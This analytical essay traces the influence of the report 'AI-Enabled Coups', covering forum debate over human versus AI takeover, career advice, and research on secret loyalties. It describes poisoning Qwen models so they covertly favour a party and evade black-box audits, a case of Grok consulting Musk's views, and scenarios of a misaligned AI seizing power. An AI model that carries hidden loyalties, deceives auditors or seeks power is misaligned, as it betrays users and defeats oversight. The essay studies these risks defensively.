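The longest exchange was about whether preventing coups is a good aim at all. Davidson had argued in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Current models are already more patient and honest than most people, although training them to pursue economic goals could make later ones less nice. In a footnote to the forum announcement, he added that coups would deserve attention even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people worked on the problem.

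One commenter thought this logic failed because a human takeover might prevent something ten times worse if it ended the competition that makes AI dangerous. Another argued that, on these assumptions, making a human takeover slightly more likely is beneficial whenever the chance of an AI takeover exceeds 10%.

Suppose that an AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. Suppose also that the chance of an AI takeover is 20% if no human seizes power. Raising the chance of a human takeover by one percentage point, with the other outcomes reduced proportionally, lowers the chance of an AI takeover by 0.2 points. That preserves 0.2% of the future's expected value, while the added chance of a human takeover loses 0.1%, leaving a net gain of 0.1%. If the chance of an AI takeover is only 5%, the change preserves just 0.05% and does more harm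 than good.

One participant noticed that the argument depends on the word "proportionally". Finnveden accepted that the risk of an AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, but denied that the coup would have caused most of that reduction. Anyone attempting a coup has to trust AI with enormous power, and can't easily use other people to control it because most people oppose the plan. A misaligned system (one with goals its makers didn't intend) would then have an excellent chance to keep the power for itself. If it hands the power to the plotter, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Human takeovers would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. In the example, if only 5% of the replaced futures would have ended in an AI takeover, the coup does net harm even though the overall risk is 20%.

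Someone disputed the first half of this, arguing that a coup in one country might leave the international race as reckless as before, and that a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place only while that was convenient. They added that people who had failed to prevent a coup had probably neglected basic work on alignment too. Finnveden replied that a country with a big lead could probably end the race, but conceded that this wouldn't work if the race was very close. He also thought that if AI was bound to displace the ruler, the situation might count as an AI takeover from the start.

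Despite this disagreement, the original objection holds only if coups replace many AI takeovers and also leave little risk of one afterwards. If the risk of a later AI takeover is still 15% after the coup, the expected loss is 15% plus a tenth of the remaining 85%, or 23.5%, compared with 20% without a coup.

In another reply, someone, probably Davidson, conceded that the footnote had ignored how work against coups might affect the risk from AI, but argued that the effect would usually be good. If a person can use AI to seize a country, the winner of the race gains enormous personal power and can dominate the losers, so everyone has more reason to hurry. A misaligned AI could also divide people by offering ambitious ones a chance to gain power. And someone preparing a coup might train AI to deceive auditors, or carry out an AI adviser's plan without fully understanding it.

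According to the same reply, audits for hidden goals, protection against tampering and clear rules for military AI should reduce both risks. Disclosure of capabilities probably should too, though this is less certain. A single national AI project is a harder case because, by the reply's guess, it would make a human takeover more likely but a misaligned AI less likely.

Publicity about coups is therefore easiest to defend when it leads people to demand better audits and security. If it mainly turns them against centralised projects, its benefit depends on which risk is larger. If it makes leaders race harder, as the cynical commenter feared, it could increase both risks.

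### Interviews, careers and money

Davidson spent much of 2025 explaining the argument on podcasts. He appeared on 80,000 Hours in April, on the Future of Life Institute Podcast in July, in an episode titled *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), and on AXRP in August. In December, Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours and referred back to Davidson's episode. These programmes brought the idea to people who would never read the full report, though most of their listeners already follow AI.

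80,000 Hours also brought the subject into its career advice. It listed the report first among the suggested readings in *AI-enabled power grabs*, an early version of its guide *Extreme power concentration*. Hadshar, who wrote the later version, ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. She knew of a few dozen people working to reduce it, not all of them full-time, and as of September 2025 only one public round of grants, worth $4 million. When she announced the guide, a grant-maker at Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, invited people with plans in the area to apply for career funding.

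A few dozen people is a small field, though larger than the one the report's authors knew of in April 2025. The report doesn't deserve credit for all of the growth, because Hadshar's count covers a wider subject, including the ways extreme wealth or control of information could concentrate power.

Her guide also contains the clearest statement by any of the report's three authors that such work can be an infohazard. Hadshar warns that efforts to prevent extreme concentration of power could "directly give power-seeking actors ideas" by publicising how small groups might gain power, or set off a scramble in which people seize power because they think everyone else is about to. She considers detailed threat modelling easier to misuse than audits or transparency measures. She also recommends less adversarial language, noting that "power grabs" sounds more provocative than "power concentration".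 Partly because of these dangers, she advises most people to keep the risk of extreme power concentration in mind but not to work on it directly yet.

By that standard, the pages of *AI-Enabled Coups* that describe routes to a coup are some of the riskier work. Yet Hadshar, who as a co-author is hardly a neutral judge, recommends the report to readers new to the subject. She evidently thinks its benefits outweigh the danger of giving someone ideas.

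### Research on secret loyalties

Secret loyalties, the danger that Davidson found hardest to demonstrate in 2025, have attracted the most technical work. In January 2026 a Forethought researcher published *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, which proposes experiments to stop attackers from creating such loyalties. Data poisoning means slipping examples into a model's training data to change how it behaves.

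In May, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger reported the first experiment to build models with narrow secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) credits Davidson and his co-authors with identifying hard-to-detect loyalties as a risk factor for coups. Lamerton and Roger trained openly available Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to favour a particular party under certain conditions. They gave auditors five levels of information and access, but did not let them examine the models' internal workings. Auditors did better once they knew whom a model served, but still caught few of the loyalties. Asking the models directly never exposed a loyalty, but inspecting the training data reliably revealed the poisoned examples.

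The experiment is real progress on a question that the 2025 report had to address mostly through argument. It supports the report's request that auditors see training data, but anyone planning to corrupt a model can also learn from it where to hide the evidence. The experiment did not produce anything close to the human-like spy that Davidson feared. *AI Integrity* (2026), a June report on defending models against tampering, describes sophisticated secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat of this kind, but says that current models lack the awareness and agency for them.

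Joe Kwon and eleven colleagues, including Davidson, Lamerton and Roger, asked other researchers to join the work on secret loyalties in AI. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, they propose five lines of research, from building test models to removing loyalties after training. They also cite an incident that made an undisclosed allegiance easier to imagine. In July 2025, users found that the chatbot Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, said the behaviour was unintended.

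Kwon and colleagues addressed the risk of publishing dangerous details more directly than the coup report had. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a forum summary of the paper, they say they want researchers to share test models under "responsible disclosure standards", but they don't explain what those standards are. When a reader objected that the work seemed very dual-use, meaning attackers could also use it, one author agreed. Speaking only for themselves, the author suggested that researchers could build secretly loyal models and publish what they learned from studying them, but not how they built them.

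Withholding the method would protect it better than publishing it in full, but other laboratories couldn't easily repeat the experiment, and defenders might need to know how an attack works before they can look for it. Tiered disclosure would reduce both problems. So far only one author has suggested it, and the field has not adopted it as a rule.

The difficulty will grow as more people enter the field. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* advertises a research traineeship with projects on how someone could install a secret loyalty without human overseers noticing. Applicants should be able to think like attackers as well as auditors. Thinking like an attacker is standard practice in security research, but it produces the knowledge that Hadshar considers easiest to misuse.

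Much of this activity comes from a small network of people and organisations. Kwon had worked on threat modelling with Forethought, Davidson co-wrote the ICML paper, and the Future of Life Institute both interviewed Davidson and funded the experiment by Lamerton and Roger. Later papers, including *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), have begun to cite the work. But even a dozen citations from within this network are weaker evidence of influence than a few from people with no previous connection to Forethought.

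Research recommendations are also a long way from company policy. Kwon and colleagues ask AI developers to trust nobody by default with access to the training process, including executives, and ask governments to buy AI from several suppliers. Both requests closely resemble the coup report's advice, but they are still only requests. Either might be adopted out of fear of foreign spies, so a new safeguard wouldn't prove that the report had caused it.

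### Claude Mythos and exclusive access

In 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the report's ideas to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At first only staff and a few customers could use it. Anthropic then gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before other developers built similarly capable models.

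The writer thought this was a sensible precaution, and it fits the report's view that people who secure critical systems should get cyber capabilities first. But it also let one private company decide which institutions were important enough to protect and who could be trusted with the model, which is a mild form of exclusive access. The writer concluded that the nearer danger was a handful of companies controlling who could use such systems and who could defend against them, rather than an AI carrying out a coup on its own.

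The post shows why the report's vocabulary can be useful. Someone worried only about terrorists and hackers would think a restricted release was clearly safer, but someone who had read about exclusive access would also ask who controls the restrictions.

The writer's claims about coups are less well supported. The writer argued that Mythos made it more plausible for a small group to hack a country's autonomous weapons during a political crisis. That would require a military that had already deployed such weapons widely, and an attacker would need more than skill at finding flaws in ordinary software. The writer also sketched a new, less dramatic path to a coup, using technology much closer to being available. Publishing one threat model had prompted a stranger to publish another, which could help both defenders and plotters.

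### Why the harm is hard to see

The visible effects of the report may make publishing it look better than it was, because benefits are easier to see than harms. Researchers cite the work they build on, and companies often announce new safeguards. But a person who got the idea of a coup from the report would hide their plans, and might not act for years because the necessary AI did not exist in 2025.

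The lack of known misuse is strong evidence against misuse only if misuse would probably have been discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 5% chance the report would lead someone to start planning a coup, and a 10% chance that outsiders would have discovered the plan by now. Finding no plan lowers the probability that a hidden one exists from 5% to about 4.5% (0.05 × 0.9 ÷ 0.995). If the chance of discovery were 80%, the probability would fall to about 1%. Early preparations for an AI-enabled coup look like ordinary business, so 10% is probably closer to the true chance of discovery.

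Some of the benefit is also invisible, because an executive who drops a plan after reading about the obstacles won't tell anyone, and an engineer who refuses a suspicious request may never learn what it was for. The visible benefits have to be compared with what would have happened without the report. Researchers were already studying sleeper agents before April 2025, and the Grok incident might have prompted work on hidden loyalties anyway.

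Records of particular decisions would be better evidence of the report's effects than citation counts. A company might explain that it had restricted its executives' access to model training because of the risk of a coup, or an employee might describe recognising a warning sign from the report. Evidence of harm could include a plotter's messages showing where the idea came from, if investigators ever obtained them.
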